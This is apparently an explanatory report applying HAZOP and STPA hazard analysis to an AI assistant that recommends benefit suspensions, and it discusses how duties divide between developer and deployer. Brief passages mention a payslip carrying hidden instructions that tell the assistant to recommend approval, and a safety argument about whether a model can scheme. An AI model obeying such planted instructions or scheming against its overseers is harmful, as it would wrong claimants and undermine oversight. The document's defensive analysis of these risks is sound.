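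Guide words prompt people to think, so the results also depend on what those people know. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) notes that the effectiveness of SHARD, a version of HAZOP for information flows, depends on analysts thinking creatively and investigating causes thoroughly. BSI's edition always requires the viewpoints of the designer and the user. The city could meet that requirement with a software engineer and a caseworker, but perhaps neither has lived without savings or shared an email account with a former partner. The 2016 edition adds that other stakeholders might need to take part. A welfare adviser would be a sensible choice.

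A knowledgeable team can also agree too easily. Primatech suggests appointing a devil's advocate and including a senior engineer who has never worked with the process. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests for the people who make safety decisions about AI. In one, they have 90 minutes to find unrecorded objections without automated help, using adapted guide words such as "assumed" and "deferred". In another, they predict how the hazards would shift after a change they hadn't known about, such as a halving of the capacity for human oversight. For the benefits team, that change could be a cut in the number of caseworkers, which would leave every step in its diagram the same.

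## Finding unsafe decisions and missing feedback with STPA

After a staff cut at the benefits office, each caseworker knows less about a claim before stopping the payment. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) helps analysts find such hazards. They describe the office as people and machines that give commands and get information back about the results, then look for commands that would cause harm and reasons someone might give them.

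### Safety as a control problem

STPA is based on an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Under STAMP, an accident happens because the people and machines in charge did not keep the system within safe limits. The reason may be a broken part, but it may also be a bad rule, a late command, or a controller who doesn't know what is going on. Leveson and Thomas (2018) contrast this model with the view that accidents start when a part fails and sets off a chain of events.

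Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the descent engines on landing. Sensors in the legs signalled the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. An engineer who inspected each part separately would have found nothing broken, because the false signals were normal for the sensors and nobody had included them in the software's requirements. The software treated one as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

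The method has four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to whom. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that would lead to a hazard. Finally, they work out loss scenarios, which explain why those commands might be given.

SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025) defines what analysts must produce at each step. Task force chair Vernacchia (2025) reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* that practitioners from more than 47 companies wrote it over five years. The standard covers processes that consist only of data, such as an online map, so it also covers a benefits office.

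### Losses, hazards and the control structure

Analysts find the losses by asking what each group with a stake in the system values, then turning each answer into something to avoid. A short version for the benefits office might look like this.

| Loss | Hazard | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| L1: A household loses income it is entitled to, and perhaps its home | H1: The city withholds payment from an eligible household | The city must not withhold payment from an eligible household |
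| L2: A household falls into debt to the city | H2: The city pays a household more than it is entitled to | The city must not overpay a household |
| L3: A claimant's private information leaks | H3: Somebody with no right to a claimant's information can read it | Only people with a right to the information may read it |

Leveson and Thomas recommend listing no more than seven to ten hazards and describing them in general terms, because the team identifies their causes later. An STPA team therefore starts with a standard of harm that is separate from the design. The HAZOP team had trouble judging the 14-day rule because it lacked such a standard.

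Each constraint is the negation of a hazard. Leveson and Thomas also recommend stating what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, if the city withholds payment from an eligible household, it must find out and restore the payment before the rent is due. This requirement is harder to meet because somebody has to learn that the household was eligible.

The control structure is usually a diagram with authority running down and feedback up. The table below gives the same information for the benefits office and assumes that the city has a separate appeals team.

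| Controller | Commands | What they act on | Feedback the controller gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| City managers | Set the waiting period, the staffing and the processing-time target | Caseworkers and the assistant | Number of claims decided and average time per claim |
| Caseworkers | Approve, refuse or suspend a claim; lift a suspension | The claimant's payment | The case file, the assistant's recommendation, and confirmation that the payment has stopped |
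| The assistant | Request a document | Claimants | Uploaded documents, and failure notices from closed email accounts |
| Appeals team | Restore a payment | The claimant's payment | The claimant's account of what happened |

In STPA, every controller also has a control algorithm, which is how it decides what to do, and a process model, which is its picture of the situation. A caseworker's control algorithm might be to suspend after 14 days of silence, and their process model might include the belief that the claimant got the request. Software has a process model too, and the lander's was wrong when it registered a landing that had not happened.

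Simply laying out the structure can expose problems. Here, the appeals team learns which suspensions were wrong, but the caseworkers and managers don't. Two controllers also act on the same payment without telling each other, so the appeals team could restore a payment on Monday and a caseworker could suspend it again on Tuesday because the assistant still hasn't found a payslip in the file.

The assistant's place in the control structure depends on how the office works. Rismani and colleagues faced the same question about a hospital alert. The alert is feedback if physicians may ignore it, but it controls them if the hospital requires them to act on it. The city's caseworkers can overrule the assistant, so the table treats its recommendation as information. If managers began requiring a written justification for every disagreement, an accurate structure would probably place the assistant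 above the caseworkers. Leveson and Thomas think such choices seldom change the results much, since analysts who mistake a command for feedback should find the same problem when they examine feedback.

### Four ways to get a suspension wrong

Analysts next take each command and consider four ways it could lead to a hazard: the controller doesn't give it, gives it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. The last applies only to commands with a duration, such as a suspension, which lasts until somebody lifts it.

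| Type | Unsafe control action for "suspend payment" | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | The caseworker does not suspend payment when the claimant has started a job that ends the entitlement | H2 |
| Given | The caseworker suspends payment when the household is eligible and the claimant never received the request | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The caseworker suspends payment before the claimant's employer has issued the payslip | H1 |
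| Wrong duration | The caseworker keeps the suspension in force after the payslip has arrived | H1 |

The "not given" row matters because a city that worried only about wrongful suspensions might stop suspending payments altogether. Some households would then receive money for months after their entitlement ended and have to pay it back.

The timing row covers the employer who issues payslips at the end of the month, a case missing from the HAZOP worksheet. The case appears here because an eligible household lost its payment, which is a hazard even if the rule allowed it.

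Each entry describes the facts that make the command unsafe and leaves out what the caseworker believed. An entry such as "The caseworker suspends payment because she thinks the claimant ignored the request" would already name a cause, and the team might not look for others. The team also includes unsafe commands that have existing safeguards. The claimant can appeal, for example, but the appeal might take longer than the landlord is willing to wait.

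Leveson and Thomas state that the four types provably cover every way a command can be unsafe. "Given", for example, includes giving too much, such as suspending the whole payment when only a childcare supplement is in doubt. But the proof doesn't ensure that an analyst will find every situation in which each type arises. An analyst who had never heard of monthly payslips could fill in the timing row with another case and never consider them.

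*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that timing and duration may need the most attention when software acts faster than the people in charge of it. The assistant sends messages without approval, so if an update gave it the wrong deadline, it could send that deadline to dozens of claimants before a caseworker read the first message.

### Why a caseworker would approve a wrongful suspension

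To build a loss scenario, an analyst starts from one unsafe control action and works backwards to its causes. Leveson and Thomas list four reasons why a controller might give such a command: the controller has failed physically, its way of deciding is flawed, another controller has given it an unsafe command, or its picture of the situation is wrong. A wrong picture usually comes from feedback that is false, late, misread or missing.

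In one scenario, the caseworker suspends payment to an eligible household that never received the request. The case file shows a message and no reply for 14 days, so the caseworker approves the assistant's recommendation. The claimant appeals, and five weeks later the appeals team restores the payment and closes the case, but nobody tells the caseworker. As far as the caseworker knows, the recommendation was right, like all the earlier ones, so there seems little reason to spend time checking the next one. Processing times fall, which the managers take as a sign that the assistant is working well.

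Some invented numbers show how much caseworkers could underestimate the assistant's error rate. Suppose the assistant recommends 800 suspensions a year, 100 for each of the eight caseworkers, and one in ten is wrong. If the caseworkers approve them all, each wrongly suspends ten households a year and hears about none of them. Sending the results of appeals back to the caseworkers would reveal only some of these mistakes. If a quarter of the affected claimants appeal, each caseworker would hear of two or three mistakes in 100 decisions and might conclude that the assistant is wrong about 2.5% of the time, when the true figure is 10%.

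Better feedback would have to include people who don't appeal. The city could phone a random tenth, or 80, of the claimants it suspends. It would expect to find about eight wrongful suspensions among them, which it could report to caseworkers and managers. The calls would miss any claimants whose phone numbers are out of date.

Without this analysis, a manager who learned of the wrongful suspensions might send the caseworkers on a course about checking more carefully. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case at the University of Graz, where pilots kept breaking the pedals of a flight simulator. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it comes to a stop, but the simulator didn't reproduce this movement, so pilots braked harder and longer than they needed to. The university could have blamed the pilots, trained them or bought stronger pedals, but the best solution was to improve the software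 to give pilots the missing feedback.

Harm can also occur when a correct command has no effect. For example, if the payment software closes the month's run on the 27th and a caseworker lifts a suspension on the 28th, the household would wait another month for its money. Analysts therefore trace what happens after each command as well as what led to it.

Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing a scenario like this one to a list of factors, such as "old address", "no time to check" and "no feedback". Like the rows of an aspects register, the items on such a list are not linked. The scenario links them and explains why the mistakes would continue after the city had corrected one claimant's address.

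### Applying STPA to AI systems

Engineers developed STPA for systems such as aircraft, where people mostly agree on what counts as an accident. Rismani and colleagues examined whether it also suits AI by trying it on three systems, and turned their experience into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems).

| System | Type of AI | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
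| Early warning of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, in premature babies | Linear regression | The data team chooses inputs that already reflect a doctor's suspicion of sepsis |
| Automatic insulin dosing for people with diabetes | Reinforcement learning | The pump does not release enough insulin at the time it is needed |
| Storyboards for video artists | Text-to-image model | Developers set a filter's threshold badly, and harmful images get through |

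Rismani and colleagues drew three control diagrams for each system, nine in all, covering stages such as data collection, model development and everyday operation. The sepsis example shows why they included development as well as use. The model is supposed to warn doctors before they suspect sepsis. If its inputs contain signs that doctors already suspect it, the model could score well in tests without warning them any earlier.

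They found that the four steps needed few changes. The main difficulty was deciding what to count as a loss, since the candidates ranged from a baby's death to a physician's reputation and an artist's creativity. To decide, they recommend using published lists of AI harms, sector regulations and consultation with affected communities. The model is also hard to represent in a control diagram, because developers choose its architecture and data but do not directly control what it learns.

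The lead author carried out the analyses, and the other authors reviewed them. Four graduate students then tried an early version of the guideline. This is reasonable evidence that people can apply STPA to quite different AI systems. It doesn't show how many hazards they missed, and none of the three systems was an AI agent.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar and can list events, change them and send emails. In their example, the user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a meeting with a colleague to make room for it, then tells the colleague why. Each tool works correctly, but passing information from one to another causes harm.

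Doshi and colleagues derived two requirements from what the user and the colleague value: emails must leave out private details unless the user has agreed to include them, and the agent must promptly tell everyone affected about a change. They rewrote these as rules that separate software could enforce before each use of a tool, so that safety wouldn't depend on the agent following its instructions. An automatic search of a formal model quickly found privacy leaks without the rules and none with them. The search covered only sequences of limited length in that model, and the researchers had not yet built the enforcement software. They also considered only agents with one narrow task, because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do anything.

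### Duties with no named owner

Analysts can also treat an AI developer's own offices as a deployment context. The workshop paper *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) studies a generic developer that uses an AI coding agent internally. It bases its description of the developer on public material, including legislation, risk reports and companies' safety frameworks.

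Carlucci and colleagues used STPA along with two related methods. Their findings on governance come from one of these, System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which analysts apply to a written description of how an organisation intends to control something. Analysts check whether each control loop in the description has a named controller, gives that controller the necessary feedback and fits with the other loops. Carlucci's team built a model with 21 rows and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies.

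Four duties had no named owner:

- keeping the rules on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or redirecting the AI's work
- reporting incidents

The published material named nobody responsible for risk assessment. This matters especially because the law already requires developers to assess risk, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible. The material also named somebody who could expand the use of a model but nobody who could reduce it. Where it described how the company enforces certain rules, it often did not identify who writes and revises them.

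Carlucci and colleagues note that a company may have an owner for each duty without publishing the name. They also combined material from several sources, so a gap in their model doesn't establish that any particular company has that gap. Their finding is about what outsiders can verify, so tests of what an AI model can do would not have revealed it.

The benefits office could check its own structure the same way. Its managers decided to introduce the assistant, but the description of the office doesn't specify who may switch it off if wrongful suspensions rise, or how that person would learn of the rise.

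### The effort, and drafting with language models

STPA takes time and expertise. The small control structure above contains nine commands, which makes 36 combinations with the four types of unsafe control action. If each combination produced one unsafe control action with three scenarios, the team would have 108 scenarios to write and read, before adding the supplier or the payment software. A city might accept that much work for a system that determines whether people can pay their rent, but few companies would do it for an ordinary app.

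In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) propose having a language model draft much of the analysis while people make the judgements. They demonstrated this with GPT-4o, now an old model, on a simple chatbot that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. The model could work through all the losses in a few minutes for less than $2.

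Some of the results went beyond the obvious danger of wrong information, such as the risk that the chatbot might send people to ecologically sensitive areas or onto trails in hazardous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated many of the hazards otherwise. The model also proposed 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, and the researchers pursued designs for three hazards. When they examined their own design, they noticed they had planned a dashboard for monitoring the chatbot without making sure anybody would look at it.

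Fifty hazards is still at least five times what Leveson and Thomas recommend, and some are not hazards by their definition. One is "System lacks a centralized dashboard or knowledge repository for monitoring performance and user feedback". This describes a missing solution, so inverting it gives a requirement to build a dashboard, regardless of what harm the dashboard is supposed to prevent. Hong and colleagues' position paper gives one example and does not compare the drafts with an expert's analysis. The low price covers only the drafting, and somebody must still read the results and decide what matters.

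The number of unsafe control actions produced depends heavily on the choice of language model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type, so that the model cannot skip one unnoticed. They ran it with five models on an automatic braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller. GPT-4o produced an average of 45 unsafe control actions per system, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 183. Repeated runs of the same model usually gave similar numbers, so most of the difference came from the models.

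The blank entries couldn't prevent this because the model also draws the control structure. If it leaves out the appeals team, the tool creates no entries for that team's commands, and the finished table still looks complete. A longer list may also contain more repeated or irrelevant entries, so 183 isn't necessarily better than 45. Carlucci and colleagues, who used a language model to propose loss scenarios, warn that such help can skew which scenarios people consider.

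### Different diagrams, unranked results and outside attackers

Carlucci and colleagues expect that human analysts working from the same documents would also draw different control structures and find different hazards. They regard this as normal for such methods, which are meant to make judgements visible so that others can challenge them. That is a fair defence, but visibility helps only if somebody does challenge the judgements. In the benefits office, an analyst who left appeals outside the system boundary would miss both the lack of feedback and the risk of a second suspension. A caseworker and a welfare adviser should therefore review the diagram before the team analyses the commands.

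Some relationships are also hard to represent as commands and feedback, such as the shared decisions and social influence that Rismani and colleagues mention. Two caseworkers who discuss difficult claims over lunch may prevent many mistakes, but because neither controls the other, an analyst could easily leave their conversation out of the diagram.

After finishing the analysis, the city still has to decide which results to address first. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they lead to, which separates a lost home from a minor inconvenience. But three of the four unsafe suspensions above lead to the same loss, so they would tie. Likelihood could break the tie, but Leveson and Thomas doubt that anyone can give meaningful probabilities for software and human decisions. Carlucci and colleagues left their results unranked because they had no operational data and didn't want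 to imply false precision. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident records. The city can see its own records, and could start by counting how often its appeals team restored payments for each reason over the past year. The SAE standard has an appendix on STPA and risk estimation, according to Vernacchia.

Deliberate misuse needs separate treatment, although Leveson and Thomas do include attackers in the search for loss scenarios. They ask whether somebody could forge, block, alter or intercept a command or its feedback. In the benefits office, this might lead the team to consider a forged payslip, or an uploaded document with hidden text that tells the assistant to recommend approval. The question works here because the attacker interferes with something on the diagram.

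The city's analysis doesn't help with a stranger who uses the same language model to plan an attack elsewhere, because the city's diagram contains no command or feedback involving that person. The model's developer could draw a larger diagram that includes its customers, but the developer would still need capability tests to learn what the model enables an attacker to do.

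## Turning hazards into requirements and dividing them between developer and deployer

A hazard analysis gives the benefits office a list of dangerous situations, which the team must turn into requirements that people can follow and check. For each hazard, the team writes a constraint that rules it out and specifies what must happen if the constraint is broken. It then names an owner, chooses the evidence that would show compliance, and records which harm the requirement prevents. The owner may be the company that develops the model or the city that deploys it.

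### From a hazard to a checkable requirement

Inverting the first hazard in the STPA example gave the constraint "the city must not withhold payment from an eligible household", which is correct but too general for a caseworker to act on. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a more specific sentence pattern for each type of unsafe control action.

| Type | Pattern | Requirement for the benefits office |
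|---|---|---|
| Not given | Must give the command when a condition holds | The caseworker must suspend payment when the claimant has started a job that ends the entitlement |
| Given | Must not give the command when a condition holds | The caseworker must not suspend payment over a missing document when the file has no proof that the claimant received the request |
| Wrong time or order | Must give the command within a set time of an event | The caseworker must suspend payment over a missing payslip no earlier than 7 and no later than 21 days after the employer issues it |
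| Wrong duration | Must stop within a set time of an event | The caseworker must lift the suspension within one working day after the payslip arrives |

The "given" row refers to proof in the file because a caseworker can't see whether a message reached the claimant. A requirement has to use something its owner can observe, and the team should check that it is a good substitute for the fact itself. A delivery notice from an email server would be a poor substitute, since an abandoned account still accepts mail. An action by the claimant, such as confirming receipt, would be better proof.

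The constraint will sometimes fail, so the city must also find wrongful suspensions and restore the payments before the rent is due. A rule that only required payment within a day of a successful appeal would not help a household that never appealed.

The *STPA Handbook* then divides each constraint into responsibilities for particular controllers. On an aircraft, for example, the flight crew decide when to brake, and an automatic unit pulses the brakes during a skid. The evidence should let an outsider check whether each controller has met its responsibilities. Feakins and colleagues explain that evidence in a well-built safety argument consists of data or results, not further claims. A record of receipt for each suspension would therefore count as evidence, but a statement that "caseworkers check every file carefully" would not.

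| Requirement | Owner | Evidence | Harm it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspension over a missing document without proof that the claimant received the request | Caseworkers' manager | Monthly comparison of suspensions with receipts | Lost rent money |
| Find wrongful suspensions and restore payment before the rent is due | Head of the benefits office | Calls to a random sample of suspended claimants; payment dates | Lost rent money |
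| Misread the pay on no more than 1 in 400 typed payslips | The model's developer | Test results for the version in use | Lost rent money; debt to the city |
| No health details in requests for documents | The city's software team | Automatic search of sent messages, with some read by hand | Leaked private information |

The last column links each requirement to the harm it prevents, and one requirement can prevent several harms. If a manager later wants to drop proof of receipt because it slows the office down, the table shows that this requirement protects people's rent money. Feakins and colleagues describe a similar record, the hazard log, which organisations use to track hazards and assign actions to address them.

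Safety engineers also try to eliminate a hazard before they write rules for managing it. If the city could take earnings directly from tax records, it wouldn't need most payslips, and there would be no unanswered requests for them. It would then have to consider what happens when a tax record is wrong.

### Two ways to meet the same limit

No office can guarantee that it will never suspend a valid claim, so someone has to decide how many wrongful suspensions are tolerable. Safety engineers call the risk that remains after all precautions "residual risk". According to Feakins and colleagues, the owner of that risk decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it. Suppose the head of the benefits office sets a limit of 40 wrongful suspensions a year, or one for every 1,000 claims.

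Suppose also that the assistant wrongly recommends suspension for 2% of claims, a much higher rate than in the STPA example, and that caseworkers overturn 60% of these recommendations. The number of people who wrongly lose payments is

wrongful suspensions = claims × error rate × (1 − overturn rate)

which gives 40,000 × 0.02 × 0.40 = 320 a year. The city can meet its limit by improving either rate, or both.

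| Error rate | Wrong recommendations | Overturn rate | Wrongful suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 800 | 60% | 320 |
| 2% | 800 | 95% | 40 |
| 0.25% | 100 | 60% | 40 |
| 0.5% | 200 | 80% | 40 |

A 95% overturn rate is a deployment requirement, which the city would have to meet through staffing, training and better information for caseworkers. A 0.25% error rate is mainly a model requirement, but the developer can't meet it alone because some wrong recommendations come from the city's records and rules. If old addresses caused 300 of the 800 wrong recommendations, those 300 would remain even if the model read every document perfectly. At a 60% overturn rate, 120 households would then wrongly lose payments, three times the limit.

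An average of exactly 40 is also too high a target. If the mistakes were independent, chance alone would push the total above 40 in nearly half of all years.

The error rate is easier to verify before deployment. The developer or the city can run the assistant on old claims and compare its recommendations with the correct outcomes. If it makes no wrongful recommendation in 1,197 randomly chosen claims, the city can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.25%. An assistant with a true rate of exactly 0.25% would make about three mistakes in such a test, so only a considerably better one is likely to pass. The city must also reinvestigate the old claims to establish the correct outcomes, since a wrongful suspension that nobody appealed looks correct in the file.

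The overturn rate is harder to verify because the office's records don't show how many recommendations were wrong. Suppose caseworkers rightly overturn 480 recommendations in a year. The log would look the same whether that was 60% of 800 wrong recommendations, leaving 320 households without money, or 96% of 500, leaving 20.

The city could plant recommendations it knows are wrong and block them from affecting real payments. If caseworkers overturned all 59 planted mistakes, the city could be 95% confident that they would overturn at least 95% of similar ones. This test needs far fewer cases than the error-rate test, but planted mistakes may be easier to spot than real ones. The result also applies only to the caseworkers' habits and workload at the time.

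Those habits may change as caseworkers come to trust the assistant. With an error rate of 2%, wrongful suspensions would double to 80 if the overturn rate fell from 95% to 90%, and would return to 320 if it fell to 60%. With an error rate of 0.25%, there would be at most 100 wrongful suspensions, even if caseworkers approved everything.

A more accurate model might itself lower the overturn rate, because caseworkers who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. Each of the eight caseworkers would receive about 100 wrong recommendations a year at an error rate of 2%, but only 12 or 13, about one a month, at 0.25%. The city should therefore set a maximum error rate and a minimum overturn rate, and leave a margin. An error rate of 0.25% and an overturn rate of 80% would produce about 20 wrongful suspensions a year, and the average would stay within the limit unless the overturn rate fell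 below 60%.

The city could also have a second AI system check each suspension that a caseworker approves. To cut wrongful suspensions from 320 to 40, the second system would have to catch 87.5% of them. But *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* warns that models trained on the same data are likely to have similar limitations. If half of the 320 came from payslips that both systems misread, the second system would miss at least 160. The city should measure how many of the first system's mistakes the second one catches, because the second system's general accuracy won't show this.

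Any limit on wrongful suspensions needs a matching limit on overpayments. Otherwise, an assistant could achieve an error rate of zero by never recommending suspension, and caseworkers could reach an overturn rate of 100% by overturning every recommendation.

### Capability evidence as an assumption

The city uses evidence about what a model can do as an assumption in its analysis. The calculation above, for example, assumes an error rate, and the city should record where that figure came from, including the model version, the instructions and the kinds of documents in the test. If the developer replaces the model, the assumption has no support until somebody repeats the test, even if the new model is more capable overall, because it might read most documents better but handwritten payslips worse.

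General tests can also suggest what to look for in a particular office. McDermid and colleagues propose listing the ways general-purpose models tend to go wrong, which they call "deviation classes", and asking how each could appear in an application. One class is distributional shift, in which a model receives data that differ from its training data. Engineers moving a self-driving car from France to Germany would ask whether the road signs differ, whether identical signs mean the same thing, and whether the signs are the same size, since size affects how far away the car can detect them.

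A benefits team could ask similar questions about payslips from abroad. For example, "1.250" means 1,250 in some countries and 1.25 in others. McDermid and colleagues describe their idea as speculative and a subject for research, but even an informal list of such weaknesses would give a HAZOP or STPA team something to check.

Capability evidence can also be a reason to limit permissions. Suppose the developer reports that its new model is much better at finding weaknesses in software. The assistant doesn't need this skill to read payslips, but the skill makes its access to the city's computers more dangerous, particularly if an uploaded document contains hidden instructions. The city could restrict the assistant to the file for the current claim and block its access to the internet. These limits would help even if the developer's safeguards failed.

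A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is a weaker reason to loosen permissions, because the evaluators may have failed to elicit an ability the model has. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues expect developers of the most capable models will probably soon be unable to argue that their models lack the ability to cause harm. Customers would then depend more on their own controls.

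### Components built for assumed uses

Carmakers have long bought parts from suppliers that don't know which car the parts will go into. ISO 26262, an international safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, covers this case with the "safety element out of context", a component that a supplier develops for reuse, based on assumptions about the vehicles that will contain it.

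*Using Safety Contracts to Guide the Integration of Reusable Safety Elements* (Šljivo, Gallina and colleagues) describes the procedure. Normally, engineers define a function of the vehicle, analyse its hazards and derive requirements for each part. A supplier of a reusable component has no particular vehicle to analyse, so it assumes what the requirements and the surrounding design will be, then develops and tests the component against those assumptions. A carmaker that installs the component must establish that the assumptions hold in its vehicle. *Certify the Uncertified* (2022) explains that if they don't, the carmaker must analyse the effects of the mismatch.

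Suppliers use their documentation to pass on the assumptions. *Abbreviations and Definitions*, a glossary from the chip manufacturer Microchip, defines "assumptions of use" as conditions on how a customer uses the chip, and requires whoever builds the chip into a larger system to verify and fulfil all of them.

A related standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when no part has broken but a function isn't good enough for the situation. This is closer to a model misreading a payslip. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) applies the standard to software that plans a vehicle's path. The supplier documents the software's known weaknesses, the conditions that trigger them and the assumptions about its use, including how often each weakness may appear. The carmaker then checks these assumptions for the whole vehicle.

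McDermid and colleagues think this is difficult even for an ordinary mechanical part. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for cars. A carmaker might fit a motor to each of the four wheels, or one to the rear axle and one to each front wheel. It might also drive only the rear wheels, with one motor on the axle or one on each wheel. A fault that stopped one wheel's motor could pull the car sideways, while the same fault in a rear-axle motor would affect both rear wheels. The supplier had to consider every arrangement, which is harder than analysing one actual car.

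The motor had four likely arrangements, and it turned wheels in all of them. A language model may draft legal contracts for one customer and assess benefit claims for another, so its developer can't list every use. The developer could still choose a few common uses, state its assumptions about them, and make promises that apply only where those assumptions hold.

### What a developer can promise the city

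Šljivo and colleagues write such promises as contracts, each pairing assumptions with guarantees. If the assumptions about the component's surroundings hold, the component will behave as the supplier guarantees. "Strong" contracts must hold wherever customers use the component, and "weak" ones hold only in some settings. The contracts below are invented.

| Contract | What the city must ensure | What the developer guarantees |
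|---|---|---|
| Strong | It names one model version in its settings | That version stays the same, and the city gets 90 days' notice before the developer withdraws it |
| Weak | Payslips are typed, legible and in one of four listed languages | The model misreads the pay on no more than 1 in 400 |
| Weak | The assistant can search only the file for the current claim | No guarantee about other claimants' files is necessary |

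The city could check each assumption before relying on the guarantee. If 15% of its claimants sent photographs of handwritten payslips, the figure of 1 in 400 wouldn't apply to those payslips. The city could run its own tests on them or send them to a caseworker.

The developer can't promise that claimants will receive a request, that the 14-day rule is fair, or that caseworkers will overturn mistakes. It also can't promise that the city will wrongly suspend no more than 40 claims a year, because that number depends on all three.

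Barrett and colleagues tried to use a real developer's safety argument as part of a larger one. They invented a company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people. The company wants an AI agent based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write its software. DeepMind had published an argument that the model lacked the abilities to cause severe harm by scheming, or secretly pursuing its own goals. A team of four, playing safety expert and decision-maker, spent 12 weeks on the exercise.

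They found three obstacles to reusing the argument. It covered only deployments inside Google and relied partly on Google's oversight, but "a customer acquires the AI, not the oversight environment". It also concerned severe harm, which they took to mean more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp wanted to keep losses below $10 million. Finally, the argument had unresolved weaknesses, some of which DeepMind had acknowledged.

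The team narrowed its plan from general use of the model to a coding agent for product developers, and added its own controls. It still couldn't justify deployment, so it asked instead whether the company should invest in better controls and more evidence. This was a role-play with an old model and an unfinished safety argument, so it doesn't rule out that some customers could use such an argument. But two of the obstacles, the reliance on internal oversight and the very high threshold for harm, would affect many other customers.

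Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers, like component makers in other safety-critical industries, state the conditions under which a safety claim holds, list the known ways the model can fail or be attacked, and supply test results for an identified configuration. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 12*, EU law already requires developers of general-purpose models to tell companies that build on them about the intended tasks, the types of system the model can go into and the acceptable uses. A statement that the model can process documents wouldn't give the city an error rate for payslips, so the city should ask for that rate in its contract.

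### Who should own which duty

Experts tend to assign most of the responsibility to developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the median ratings were that developers of general-purpose models are highly or primarily responsible for dealing with nearly all of 24 risks. These ratings cover broad categories of risk, so they don't establish who should meet a specific requirement, such as checking an address in a benefits office.

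The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers a more useful rule, which assigns a task to whoever has enough information, ability and opportunity to carry it out, or has substantially more of these than the others involved. Developers should run tests that require direct access to the model or its training data, and should tell their customers what they need to know. By the same rule, the city should keep addresses up to date, set deadlines and make sure caseworkers have time to check recommendations.

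The organisation that has information about a hazard isn't always the one that can control it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that users understand their own use best but may not know about failures that others found earlier in the supply chain. The developer may know that its model misreads photographs taken at an angle, while only the city knows that many claimants send such photographs. Both should therefore have a duty to share what they know, in addition to the duties each can carry out alone.

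A contract can also assign a duty to someone who can't fulfil it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reports that software providers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users, and warns that this can undermine safety when users lack practical control. For example, a clause making the city responsible for "all outputs of the assistant" might settle who pays compensation, but the city still couldn't retrain the model.

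Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to assign trained people to oversee them and to follow the provider's instructions. If deployers have reason to think that using a system as instructed may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend use and promptly inform the provider and the authorities. If they control the input data, they must ensure that the data are relevant and sufficiently representative. An old address could meet both conditions, since it is relevant to the claim and does not determine whether the data as a whole are representative. The city therefore needs its own requirement to keep addresses current.

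A deployer also takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it (activeMind.legal, *Article 25*). Retraining the model on old benefit decisions might count as a substantial modification. In June 2026, the EU's AI Office was still developing guidelines on this question, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*. Until the answer is clear, the city and its supplier should agree before each major change on who will carry out the provider's duties.

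### When to repeat the analysis

Some changes make parts of the analysis outdated. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a robot for which a new model, a higher permitted speed and a different gripping tool can each affect a different part of the safety argument. The trace from requirements to hazards helps the city find the affected parts without redoing the whole analysis. The table lists five changes that should trigger a review.

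| Change | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| New model | The developer replaces the version in use | Error rate, known weaknesses, the developer's guarantees, and permissions if the model has new abilities |
| New tool | The assistant can now stop a payment itself | The control structure, the unsafe control actions for the new command, and who can reverse it |
| New data source | The assistant starts reading tax records | How old or incomplete the records are, and who might see private details |
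| New user group | Claimants can ask the assistant for advice directly | Languages, accessibility, misuse, and what people will believe |
| New sector | The city uses the assistant for taxi licences | Losses, legal duties, affected people, and nearly all the developer's assumptions |

The city should do the review before the change takes effect. In the RobotCorp exercise, the safety argument covered three months, and a new model version could not add code to the company's products until somebody had validated it. The benefits office could similarly run a new version on old claims while the existing version continued to advise caseworkers.

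Waiting also has risks. In their analysis of the hiking chatbot, Hong and colleagues treated a change of model as a command that data scientists could give too early or too late. The data scientists might trust a new version without checking how it works with other software, or put off a necessary change because they have too much data to review. If the benefits office's current model had a security flaw, a three-month review could leave claimants' files exposed. The city should therefore decide in advance which tests an urgent update must pass, and what the assistant may do until the remaining tests are complete.

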